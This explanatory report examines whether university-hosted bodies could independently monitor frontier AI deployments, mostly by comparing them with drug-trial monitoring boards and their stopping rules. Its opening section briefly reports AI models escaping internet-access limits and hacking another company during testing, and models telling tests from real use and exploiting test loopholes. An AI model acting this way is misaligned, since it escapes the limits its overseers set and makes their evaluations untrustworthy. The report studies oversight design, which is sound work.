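# Could university-based bodies serve as independent monitors of frontier AI deployments?

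## What would a university monitor of AI deployments be?

A university monitor of AI deployments would be a university-hosted body that watches the most capable AI models while customers and the public are using them, and advises whether that use should continue. No such body is operating yet. The idea comes from medicine, where companies pay for trials of their own drugs but leave much of the work of running them and monitoring the results to outsiders, many of them at universities. Whether this would suit AI became a practical question late in 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). New York State placed a centre for the independent testing of advanced AI systems at Binghamton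 University, according to the State University of New York's release *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though the exact cutoff varies by definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as newer models improve.

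Deployment means the period in which customers or the public use a model, as opposed to testing before release. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, to also cover a company's use of a model for its own work. The wider sense matters because a monitor that watched only public use would miss what happens inside companies, where some alarming incidents have occurred. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI models that got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

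### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People use these three words loosely, and a body that does one of the jobs can easily get credit for the others.

Evaluation before release means finding out what a model can do, and what it tends to do, under test conditions. Testers check, for example, whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or will help someone grow a pathogen, and they score its answers. The company uses the scores to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Most outside scrutiny of frontier models has taken this form, with evaluators querying the model through an external interface, as Charnock and colleagues note.

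Pre-release tests have become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Better tests would not fully solve the problem. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that risks depend on how people use a system, and that connecting it to other tools can extend its abilities in ways nobody predicted.

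An audit examines the company at least as much as the model. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. An auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks claims, such as how much computing power went into training. The White House accord provides for this kind of audit. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the external auditor would assess whether a company's controls were working, and that a team inside the company would monitor model safety.

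Monitoring means tracking, for as long as a model is in use, where companies have built it into products, what users do with those products, and what harms or near misses result. Both the US standards institute's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models call for it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Outsiders have done little of it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting the assessors re-examine them. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

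Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to an AI company's systems, staff and documents, are a recent arrangement between audit and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues want them to work continuously rather than in short visits, which would bring them close to monitoring, but the proposal focuses on companies' internal use of AI.

Clinical research also separates auditing a trial from tracking its results. The international glossary of trial terms reproduced by the Global Health Training Centre defines an audit as an examination of whether people conducted, recorded and reported a trial according to its protocol and the applicable rules. An auditor could pass a trial with immaculate records even if the drug was killing patients, since other people are responsible for detecting those deaths.

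### Who does what in a drug trial

A randomised trial compares a treatment with an alternative, often a placebo, by assigning patients to one or the other at random. With enough patients, the groups will be alike in age, illness and everything else that might affect the outcome, so a large difference between them at the end is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Patients, doctors and those who judge the outcomes may all be blinded, meaning they don't know who is in which group, so that hope or suspicion doesn't bias what they report. But blinding also prevents the people closest to the patients from telling whether the treatment is harming them as a group, so somebody has to be able to see the unblinded results.

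The FDA, the US drug regulator, described the division of labour in guidance it finalised in 2006. It calls the monitoring board a data monitoring committee, while others call it a data safety monitoring board.

| Body | What it sees while the trial runs | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor: the company or agency that initiates the trial and is legally responsible for it | Reports of harm to individual patients; totals for all patients together | Whether to start, change or end the trial |
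| Research organisation, academic or contract: runs some or all of the trial for the sponsor | The data it handles, normally without the group labels | How to carry out the work the sponsor delegates |
| Ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) | The protocol, the consent form, significant new information | Whether the trial may run at the site it oversees |
| Monitoring board: independent experts, including a statistician | Accumulating results, separated by treatment group | What to recommend to the sponsor |
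| Regulator | The sponsor's application and the harms the sponsor must report | Whether the trial may proceed, and later whether the drug may go on sale |

The two kinds of research organisation differ more in affiliation and profit status than in the work they do. Fanaroff's *The Rise of Academic and Contract Research Organizations* describes academic research organisations as university-affiliated and generally not-for-profit, and contract research organisations as generally for-profit corporations. Sponsors hire both for services such as managing hospital sites, handling data and statistical analysis. Academic research organisations grew out of very large heart trials. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, for instance, developed from a trial that enrolled 41,021 heart-attack patients at 1,081 hospitals in 15 countries.

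Fanaroff reports that academic centres carried out 80% of industry-sponsored clinical research in 1988 and about 30% by the early 2000s, with contract organisations taking the rest. He attributes most of the shift to speed and cost. But academics also preferred broad questions without certain answers, and insisted on publishing promptly and without bias, which did not always suit the companies. The academic model could have the same weakness in AI if companies are free to choose their monitors, because they could choose less demanding ones.

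### One trial, from protocol to result

A company with a new drug for heart attack survivors might sponsor a trial and hire an academic research organisation. Together they write the protocol, which sets out in advance how the trial will run. They plan to follow 10,000 patients for three years, half on the drug and half on a placebo, with death as the primary outcome.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron et al., 2025) lists 34 items that a trial protocol should cover, and several concern control of the trial more than medicine. Protocol writers should state what authority the sponsor has over the design, analysis and reporting, whether the monitoring board is independent of the sponsor, who will see early results, and who makes the final decision to end the trial. These terms are much easier to agree on before anyone knows which ones will suit them.

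The company files its trial plans with the regulator, and ethics committees review the protocol for the hospitals they oversee. A committee weighs the risks to patients against the expected benefits. It may also ask whether the trial has a monitoring board and what statistical grounds there would be for stopping early. A committee that is not satisfied with the answers can keep the trial out of its own hospital, but not out of others.

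Once enrolment starts, a central computer assigns each patient to a group at random. Doctors report suspected side effects to the company, which passes them on to the FDA and the other doctors as the rules require. Staff from the company or its contractor visit hospitals to check the records. They are also called monitors, but they don't know which group each patient is in, and they are separate from the monitoring board.

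Eighteen months into the trial, 240 patients have died. The company knows that total and may well have expected it, since some heart-attack survivors die whatever they take. It does not know that 140 of the dead were on the drug and 100 on the placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

In an interim analysis, done before the trial has finished, the monitoring board reviews a closed report that gives the results by treatment group and that the sponsor does not receive. The members compare the results with a stopping boundary, a threshold set in advance that supports ending the trial if the results cross it. They look at the other side effects, argue, and recommend stopping the trial.

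Trial monitoring boards can only make recommendations. The decision belongs to the company, or to a steering committee if the company has handed over that responsibility. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft successor to the earlier guidance, keeps this arrangement. It says a board "recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify, or stop a trial", as quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Still, the company would find it hard to quietly continue a trial against a board's advice, because the doctors running it must make sure that their ethics committees hear of significant new information, which can include the board's recommendation. An ethics committee may act on that information, and FDA can also order a halt.

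If the deaths had split evenly, the board would probably have advised continuing the trial, and the company would have learned nothing beyond that advice. When the trial reaches its planned end, the statisticians find out which patients received the drug and analyse the full results. The investigators publish the results, and the company decides whether to apply for permission to sell the drug. The regulator then rules on any application.

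### The argument from analogy

The case for a university monitor is based on an analogy with drug trials. A drug company pays for a trial that could keep its product off the market, and it has a lot of money at stake. Because of that stake, it should not control the data that would reveal harm, so outsiders hold the data and can call for the trial to stop. An AI company has a comparable stake in keeping its model in use, and it holds the records of what happens when people use it. If the stake is a good reason to bring in outsiders for drug trials, it should also be a good reason to bring them in for AI deployments.

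The argument for independence rests on objectivity as well as money. FDA traces the formal monitoring board to a 1967 proposal by an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health, when the government sponsored most large trials. The concern was that people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about its early results. The same concern applies to AI developers, even if their motives are good.

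A deployed model, however, lacks the features that make a clinical trial a bounded experiment. A trial has a list of patients who agreed to take part, one drug that stays the same, a comparison group, an outcome chosen beforehand and an end date. People who use a deployed model have not enrolled in a study, and Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. The company also keeps changing the model and the software around it. The data may be split among several companies, since, as Stein and colleagues explain, one company can develop a model, a second can host it and a third can build the product that people use. In some ways a deployment is more like a drug already on the market, which regulators follow through post-marketing surveillance, with far less control over who takes it and why.

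The analogy also leaves open which medical body the university would copy. An academic research organisation is a contractor that helps the sponsor produce the evidence, while a monitoring board judges the evidence independently of the sponsor. A university monitor might do either or both, but if it did both, the same people would gather and interpret the data.

Whichever role it took, it would have to meet three conditions for the comparison to be worth much:

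1. Independence. Its members must be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and say so, without putting their income, their posts or their future access at risk.
2. Access to data. They must see what is happening to users in enough detail to detect harm, and the company must not be the one choosing what they see.
3. Influence over stopping. Advice to restrict or withdraw a model must have consequences, either because the company has bound itself to follow it or because somebody with legal power will act on it.

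In medicine, outside regulation helps meet the last condition. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" (quoted in Fanaroff) that a new drug is safe and effective before they market it. A sponsor therefore needs a result that the regulator will believe, and overruling its own monitoring board would make that harder to get. AI companies release their models without a comparable licence, so a university monitor would need another source of leverage.

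## How does a trial's monitoring board stay independent?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually picks the members of its monitoring board, gives them their task and pays them. For this reason, FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes boards as "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". Their partial independence depends on rules about who may serve and who may see the results. Those rules developed over about sixty years, and most are recommendations that a sponsor could lawfully ignore.

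### From the Greenberg Report to the current rules

A few trials had some kind of monitoring committee by the early 1960s. In 1967 the Greenberg Report proposed a formal version, which would review the accumulating data for safety, effectiveness and problems in how the trial was running. Government agencies were the main sponsors then, so the committee was not originally designed to guard against a company with a product to sell.

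Companies began using monitoring boards later, mostly from the 1990s, and partly because of outside pressure, according to the FDA. They were running more trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, and some were joint projects with government agencies that required a board. Ethics committees also worried about who was monitoring trials spread over many hospitals.

FDA has not finalised the draft guidance it published in 2024. Its website still described the draft as not in effect in July 2026, and still listed the 2006 version as final in September. Neither version is binding. US regulations require a board only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The international guideline on running trials, ICH E6(R3), which regulators and industry bodies agreed in January 2025, also makes a board optional for the sponsor.

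Many trials have no board. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report a board in 29% of the protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003, and in about 40% of trials registered on the main US registry between 2007 and 2010. A short trial of a low-risk treatment may not need a board, but there is less excuse for a protocol that doesn't state whether there will be one. In two samples of protocols from 2016, only 58% did so. The SPIRIT 2025 checklist includes this statement, with reasons if there will be no board.

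### Choosing the members

A sponsor could appoint its friends to get a compliant board, so FDA recommends that members have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee. The 2024 draft extends the limit to direct competitors, presumably because someone with a stake in a rival drug might want the trial to fail. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve either, because knowing the early results could change whom they recruit and how closely they watch them. The agency also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment, which it regards as an intellectual conflict of interest.

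Stricter limits would keep some experts off the board, because the people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it. A board without their expertise might miss or misread a problem. FDA therefore tolerates past ties. It also lets the sponsor decide whether a candidate is too close to the company.

VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), shows how this can go wrong. Its results, published in 2000, showed more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004. In 2006 the US broadcaster NPR reported that the chair of VIGOR's monitoring board and his wife had owned more than $70,000 of Merck stock, and that he had agreed to a paid consulting contract with Merck before the trial ended. Either tie would have conflicted with the limits FDA recommended in 2006.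 The ties do not prove that money affected the board's advice, but they gave outsiders good reason to doubt it, and a board is much less useful when people doubt its advice.

Fear of a lawsuit can also sway members. Somebody may sue if a board lets a trial continue and patients die, or if it stops the trial and destroys the value of a drug. An indemnity is a promise to cover the members' legal costs and any damages. Without one, a member has a reason to favour whichever recommendation would be easier to defend in court, or to refuse to serve. DeMets, Fleming and colleagues warned in *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (2004) that the indemnity wording in company contracts sometimes protected only the sponsor.

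### The charter and the meetings

Once the members are in place, a sponsor could still delay a meeting, restrict what they see or get rid of a difficult one. The charter, a written agreement on how the board will operate, makes such moves harder to hide. FDA wants it to set out:

- when the board meets, who votes and how many members make a quorum;
- which data the members will receive, who will prepare them and who else may see them;
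- what the board may recommend;
- how to check for conflicts of interest;
- how to add or remove members or disband the board, including how to inform FDA and explain why.

Either the sponsor or the board may draft the charter, and the other then agrees to it, ideally before the first patient enrols. The FDA may ask to see it in advance. An early agreement also protects the sponsor from later accusations that it changed the procedure to suit the results.

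The board still needs to talk to the sponsor, which knows things about the drug and the trial that the members don't. Sponsor staff might know that some hospitals have had trouble collecting a particular measurement, which could make evidence of an apparent harm less reliable. Boards usually split the meeting for this reason. In the open session, company staff and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data, with data from all patients combined. They then leave, and the board discusses the closed report with only the statistician who prepared it.

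Some sponsors still send people to the closed session. FDA advises against this but does not rule it out. When this happens, it recommends that the board have the option of a further session attended only by its members.

The board could also leak information in what it tells the sponsor afterwards. If it wants no changes, its report can be a single sentence advising that the trial continue. If it wants a change, the FDA suggests that it give the sponsor only the data needed to decide.

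### Who prepares the closed report

A statistician generally extracts the results from the trial's database for the board's members, and so has a good deal of influence over what they notice. The statistician also knows which treatment is ahead.

Traditionally the trial's main statistician did this job. The arrangement is convenient, since nobody knows the trial better, and FDA accepts that it has mostly worked well. It becomes a problem when the trial needs changing. Suppose the organisers are considering a new primary outcome, and only the statistician among them knows that the drug looks better on it. Any opinion the statistician gives is now suspect, and saying nothing may not help much, because colleagues can guess the results from the statistician's expression.

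FDA prefers a separate statistician who works outside the sponsoring company and takes no part in decisions about the trial's design. The 2024 draft also distinguishes this person from the statistician who sits on the board and votes. An outsider may know the trial less well, so FDA wants them to have enough time and access to learn it. They should also be able to run extra analyses when the board asks, because the sponsor usually helps design the standard report, and a board that saw only that report could miss a harm nobody had thought to include.

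The separation is incomplete because the sponsor often hires the outside statistician too. FDA acknowledges that a statistician hired this way may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

Some boards receive results labelled only A and B, so that members don't know which group got the drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that experts generally discourage this. The board has to weigh harms against benefits, and ten extra deaths mean something different if they occurred on placebo. The labels also provide little secrecy, and the FDA treats coded results as unblinded.

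### Why the sponsor should not see interim results

The company paying for a trial is not shown its interim results by treatment group, mainly because trials often need changes along the way. For example, a rival drug may come on the market or recruitment may slow, and the sponsor may want to drop a group of patients or change an outcome measure. It can do so for any reason without being suspected of rigging the trial, as long as it has not seen those results. Once it has, even an honest change is open to doubt, and the FDA points out that nobody can measure the resulting bias or correct for it.

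Once some people in a company know a trial's interim results, investigators and patients may also find out, and people who know or guess which treatment is better behave differently. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis that found treatment effects 13% larger, on average, in trials with poor or no blinding than in double-blind trials. That figure concerns knowledge of individual patients' treatments, but leaked interim results could bias a trial in similar ways.

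Companies still have legitimate reasons to want an early look, such as deciding whether to build a factory. FDA discourages this. If a company must look, FDA suggests that it put narrow questions in writing, preferably yes-or-no questions, and share the answers only with employees who need them and will not help run the trial.

Practice is sometimes much looser. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reproduce part of the protocol for a Kenyan trial of a mosquito repellent as a model of clear reporting. The protocol sends interim data to the board, the funder, the sponsor, the company SC Johnson and an oversight contractor, and leaves the sponsor responsible for stopping the trial. It makes clear who sees the data, but the arrangement gives up most of the protection that secrecy is supposed to provide.

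This safeguard would be hard to copy for AI. A drug company can stay ignorant of its interim results because outsiders hold the record of which treatment each patient received. An AI company has its own usage records, so it could often look for a harmful trend before any outside monitor did. A university monitor could keep its own analyses private until it was ready to report, but the company would still see the underlying data.

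### What happened in the LIGHT trial

LIGHT tested whether Contrave, a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. The FDA had initially declined to approve the drug because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate. The trial enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 US centres and counted how many died of cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke.

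On paper the trial was well protected. The Cleveland Clinic's academic research organisation coordinated it, an experienced biostatistician, Thomas Fleming, chaired the monitoring board, and a separate statistical firm supported the board. But the design deliberately included an exception to the secrecy of interim results. FDA was willing to approve the drug on early results, after about a quarter of the planned 378 events, if they ruled out a doubling of cardiovascular risk. The trial would then continue until it could rule out a 40% increase. A small team at the sponsor, Orexigen, therefore had to see the first interim results to file them, but nobody involved in running the trial was to know them.

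The board released those results to Orexigen in November 2013. By the time FDA approved the drug in September 2014, it had learned that far more people knew the results than the filing required. They included a wide group within the company and some of its business partners, according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*. FDA announced that it would no longer accept LIGHT as proof that the drug did not raise risk by 40%, but encouraged the company to finish the trial.

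In March 2015 Orexigen made the results public through a securities filing and a patent on a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that the trial's leader, Steven Nissen, said he and others had pleaded with the company not to disclose the data.

*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) shows that the apparent benefit then faded. The hazard ratio compares the rate of events in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.59 means a rate 41% lower on the drug.

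| Share of planned events | Patients with an event, placebo | Patients with an event, drug | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.90) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (0.57 to 1.34) |
| 64%, when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (0.65 to 1.38) |

The first is a conventional 95% interval. The other two are wider 99.7% intervals because the plan for repeated checks required stronger evidence at that stage.

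Subtracting the first row from the second shows the reversal more clearly. Between the two analyses, another 43 patients on placebo and 55 on the drug had an event. The early data also contained a warning. At the first analysis, 19 patients on placebo and 5 on the drug had died of cardiovascular causes, but most of that gap came from deaths among patients who had already stopped taking their assigned pills (12 on placebo and 1 on the drug), so it is hard to attribute to the drug.

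The academic steering committee recommended ending the trial in May 2015, and the companies agreed. Nissen explained to TCTMD that patients could now leave to take a drug already on sale, and that doctors who had read about a 41% reduction would hesitate to let anyone be assigned to placebo. Two outside experts, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty, thought the trial could have continued if its leaders had published the less flattering halfway results to correct the record. They may be right, but publishing those results would have put still more interim data in public, and FDA had already refused to rely on the trial for its main purpose.

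Nissen and colleagues concluded that the LIGHT trial could rule out a doubling of risk but not a 40% increase. A replacement trial had begun by 2016, and full results were expected four or five years later. The drug stayed on the market in the meantime.

Nothing in this story suggests the monitoring board did its job badly. It gave the data to the people entitled to them and could not control what they did next. Sharfstein suggested that investigators bypass the company and send interim results straight to FDA. AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* quotes him and Psaty as warning that approval on interim data was "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement". They also warned that further breaches might force FDA to demand complete safety trials before approving a drug.

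### Why people trust boards that sponsors pay for

Doctors, regulators and journals rely on these boards even though they know that sponsors pay them. The boards' record gives some support for this trust. Nissen told TCTMD that LIGHT was the first breakdown of its kind, and that the same two-step approach had worked for two diabetes drugs. However, leniency toward a sponsor would be harder to spot, because it would happen in private.

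Board members probably care about their reputations, but this is a weak safeguard of their independence because outsiders seldom learn who argued for what in a closed session. The people best placed to judge a member are colleagues on the board and, to some extent, the sponsors who might appoint that member again, and a sponsor may not want a tough one.

A better explanation is that members typically have other jobs. A professor or hospital specialist can afford to lose the fee for sitting on one board. Sponsors can still tempt members with consulting work, as VIGOR showed, and a rule against ongoing ties does little about a contract a member hopes to get next year. But a member who can afford to resign is in a much stronger position than an employee. A university monitor's staff might not have that freedom if AI companies funded their salaries, even though the university employed them.

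Most boards' work ends after a single trial, which also helps them stay independent because members don't need the sponsor to renew their appointment. This protection is limited, since FDA advises choosing some people who have served before, which gives members a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that appoint them. It may also be weakening, as FDA has noted that some boards now oversee a company's entire programme of trials for a product. A body that monitored AI models for as long as people used them would have no natural end date and would need regular funding.

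Monitoring boards seem to stay independent mainly because sponsors benefit from it. Sponsors need results that a regulator will believe, and a board they visibly controlled couldn't provide that credibility. Independence also leaves them free to amend the trial. FDA's 2006 guidance adds that staying blind to interim results may spare a company trouble under securities law.

This works only if someone will examine the result sceptically. FDA can ask for the board's charter before the trial, and afterwards for the records of its meetings and the data behind each interim analysis. LIGHT shows the strength and limits of that check. FDA ruled that the trial could not be used for its main purpose, but approved the drug on the same day. The company had to pay for another trial, but it could sell the drug while the question remained open. AI companies can release models without this kind of approval,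 so they have less reason to want a monitor that might embarrass them.

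## How does a monitoring board decide to stop a trial?

A trial's stopping boundary is usually stricter than the ordinary significance test, because the monitoring board looks at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect.

### Why repeated looks mislead

By convention, researchers call a difference between two treatments significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The 5% holds for a single test. The chance of a false positive rises if the organisers repeat the test as data come in and stop at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts that chance at about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

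Analyzing the data five times at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of a false positive, not 25%, because the analyses share patients. Most of the patients in the fourth analysis were also in the third, so the two results tend to agree.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. When each group had 143 patients, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the difference was far from significant. A team that stopped at the earlier point would have announced a benefit that did not exist.

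This was a practical problem when Pocock wrote. He surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials, and 33 were analysing results while their trials were still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### The stopping boundaries

Statisticians express the gap between two groups as z, the observed difference divided by the variation to expect from chance alone. For deaths in two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

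z = (deaths on the drug − deaths on placebo) / √(total deaths)

The formula uses a square root because, if the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss, and the typical gap between heads and tails in n tosses is about √n. In the heart-attack trial imagined earlier, with 140 deaths on the drug and 100 on placebo, z is 40/√240, or about 2.6. A single test is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

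The simplest stopping boundary is the Haybittle-Peto rule, which dates from 1971. In the original version, as given in course slides from the University of Washington (2023), a trial stops at an interim look only if z passes 3, and the final analysis uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96. Chance alone produces a z beyond 3 fewer than three times in a thousand, so a few interim looks add very little to the risk of a false positive. Dworkin and colleagues correct for this small added risk by setting the final threshold at 1.99 for a trial with five looks.

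Pocock's own rule uses the same threshold at every look. This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to its planned end needs stronger evidence than it would under the other rules. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, published in 1979, start extremely strict and relax as the data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
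|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 (final) | 1.99 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Many trials use the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which sets the strictest threshold for stopping at the earliest looks because early results are the least stable. If a trial reaches its planned end, the threshold for the final analysis is almost the same as it would have been without the earlier looks.

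These calculations assume that the number and timing of looks are fixed in advance, but boards meet when their members are free and call extra meetings when something worries them. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a method that doesn't need a fixed schedule, called alpha spending. Alpha is the total risk of a false positive that the trial's organisers will accept, usually 5%. They choose a function α(t) that gives how much of this risk may have been used by the time the trial has collected a fraction t of its planned information, such as deaths. At each look, the statistician sets the boundary so that a useless drug's chance of crossing it for the first time equals the increase in α(t) since the previous look.

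A popular version imitates O'Brien-Fleming. It uses about 0.3 of the 5 percentage points of false-positive risk by the halfway stage and a total of 1.9 by three-quarters, and keeps the rest for the end. A Ugandan trial of blood transfusion in cancer patients, *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, planned looks at those two stages, with boundaries of 2.96 and 2.36. If the board had met at 60% instead, the statistician would have recalculated the boundary. The method assumes that the board doesn't schedule extra looks because the result is close to the boundary, although doing so usually increases the risk only slightly.

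### Why harm needs less evidence than benefit

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with placebo in two equal groups and plans five looks at the data. At the first look, 22 patients on the drug have died and 10 on placebo. The difference is 12 and the total is 32, so z is 12/√32, or about 2.1. This would be significant if the data were tested only once. But to stop at this look, the Haybittle-Peto rule requires a z of 3 and the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires 4.56, so the trial continues under either rule.

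A board may still act. Its members would want to know whether the deaths had a common cause, whether other serious illness was also more frequent on the drug, and whether hospitals were late in reporting deaths. They could meet again in a month instead of six, and could recommend pausing enrolment or stopping the trial. If the trend is real, the next 32 deaths will include about 12 more on the drug than on placebo, and the board would have to justify waiting for them.

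Statisticians designed the boundaries above mainly to prevent false claims of benefit, which can put a useless drug into wide use. But when a board suspects harm, volunteers should not have to keep taking an unproven drug until the evidence that it kills people is overwhelming. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) therefore recommend asymmetrical boundaries, which require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They cite MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta blocker metoprolol in heart failure. Doctors had feared that beta blockers were dangerous for patients with this condition. The trial's interim boundary for benefit was 3.5, while its boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. The drug worked, and the results crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through the trial.

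Mütze and Friede (2020), in *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19*, point out that the usual boundaries are poor at detecting harm early. They tested an alternative that makes no correction for repeated looks and raises an alarm whenever z passes 1.96 in the direction of harm. The 22 deaths against 10 would trigger it. But in their simulated trials with weekly looks, a harmless drug also set off the alarm about 10% of the time. That may be tolerable because, by custom, a board has to discuss stopping when the results cross a boundary for harm but can decide against it.

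They need that freedom because early signs of harm can be wrong. DeMets and colleagues describe ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after a heart attack, in which more patients on the drug died early on. The difference had a z of about 2, almost as strong as in the example. The board let the trial continue, and after 16,000 patients, mortality was 15% lower on atenolol. A board can also have good reason to stop before the results reach the boundary. CARET, a trial of beta-carotene in smokers and asbestos workers, had not met its criteria for stopping when its board saw more lung cancer among those taking the supplement. The board recommended stopping anyway, because a Finnish trial had just found the same thing.

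The amount of evidence of harm a board should require also depends on how widely the treatment is already used. If a drug is new, stopping the trial affects few people outside it. If doctors already prescribe it widely, weak evidence may not persuade them to stop, so DeMets and colleagues would accept a longer wait for a clear answer. Waiting can harm patients in the trial. In a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, the board continued well past the point where a benefit had become very unlikely, partly because a smaller trial had found far fewer deaths on the drug. The final count was 292 deaths at the higher dose and 242 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size. Continuing settled the question for future patients but harmed some of those enrolled. A frontier model in public use would resemble the widely prescribed drug, so its monitor would probably face demands for strong evidence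 while millions of people were exposed.

### CAST: stopping for harm in 1989

The 22 and 10 come from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with irregular heartbeats die more often, so doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives, and many were already prescribing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The organisers planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that, before seeing any results, the board asked for a stricter test and added an advisory boundary for harm.

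The board first saw results in September 1988. The report labelled the groups X and Y and showed 3 sudden deaths in one and 19 in the other. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the organisers expected over the whole trial. The members decided it was too early to recommend anything, chose not to find out which group was on the drugs, and planned to meet again in six months.

Hospitals had not yet reported some of the deaths, and the late reports changed the count for that date to 10 against 22. DeMets and Friedman note that the original figures would have crossed the boundary for harm but the corrected ones would not, so if the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would then have weakened. This is a fair defence of not stopping the trial but a weaker defence of staying blind, because the members could have learned what the labels stood for and asked for the missing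 reports while the trial continued.

They did both in March 1989, after the centre handling the data had warned the sponsor that the gap was widening. By their April meeting, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on the matching placebos, which gives a z of about 3.7. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 on the placebos. The results for the three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. The sponsor heard the same day and the investigators the next. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a final estimate that patients on the two drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from an irregular heartbeat, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 7.9.

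The third drug, moricizine, had caused no obvious trouble, so the trial continued with it alone. Patients had always started with a short test period on the drugs to find out who responded, but nobody in that period took a placebo, so the organisers couldn't tell whether the drugs were causing the deaths that occurred. They added a placebo group to this period in the new design. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly in their first two weeks on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board recommended stopping moricizine as well.

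CAST's board had two advantages when it gave its advice. The trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, was a US government agency with no product to protect. The board had also set a boundary for harm before there were any results, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the boundary to fit the deaths.

### The Women's Health Initiative: stopping for harm in 2002

Harm usually emerges more slowly than it did in CAST. The Women's Health Initiative, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, gave oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo to 16,608 women past menopause. Many doctors believed the hormones would prevent heart disease. *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer* records that coronary heart disease was the main outcome for monitoring benefit, and breast cancer was the main outcome for monitoring harm. The board also had a global index that combined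 the most serious risks and benefits.

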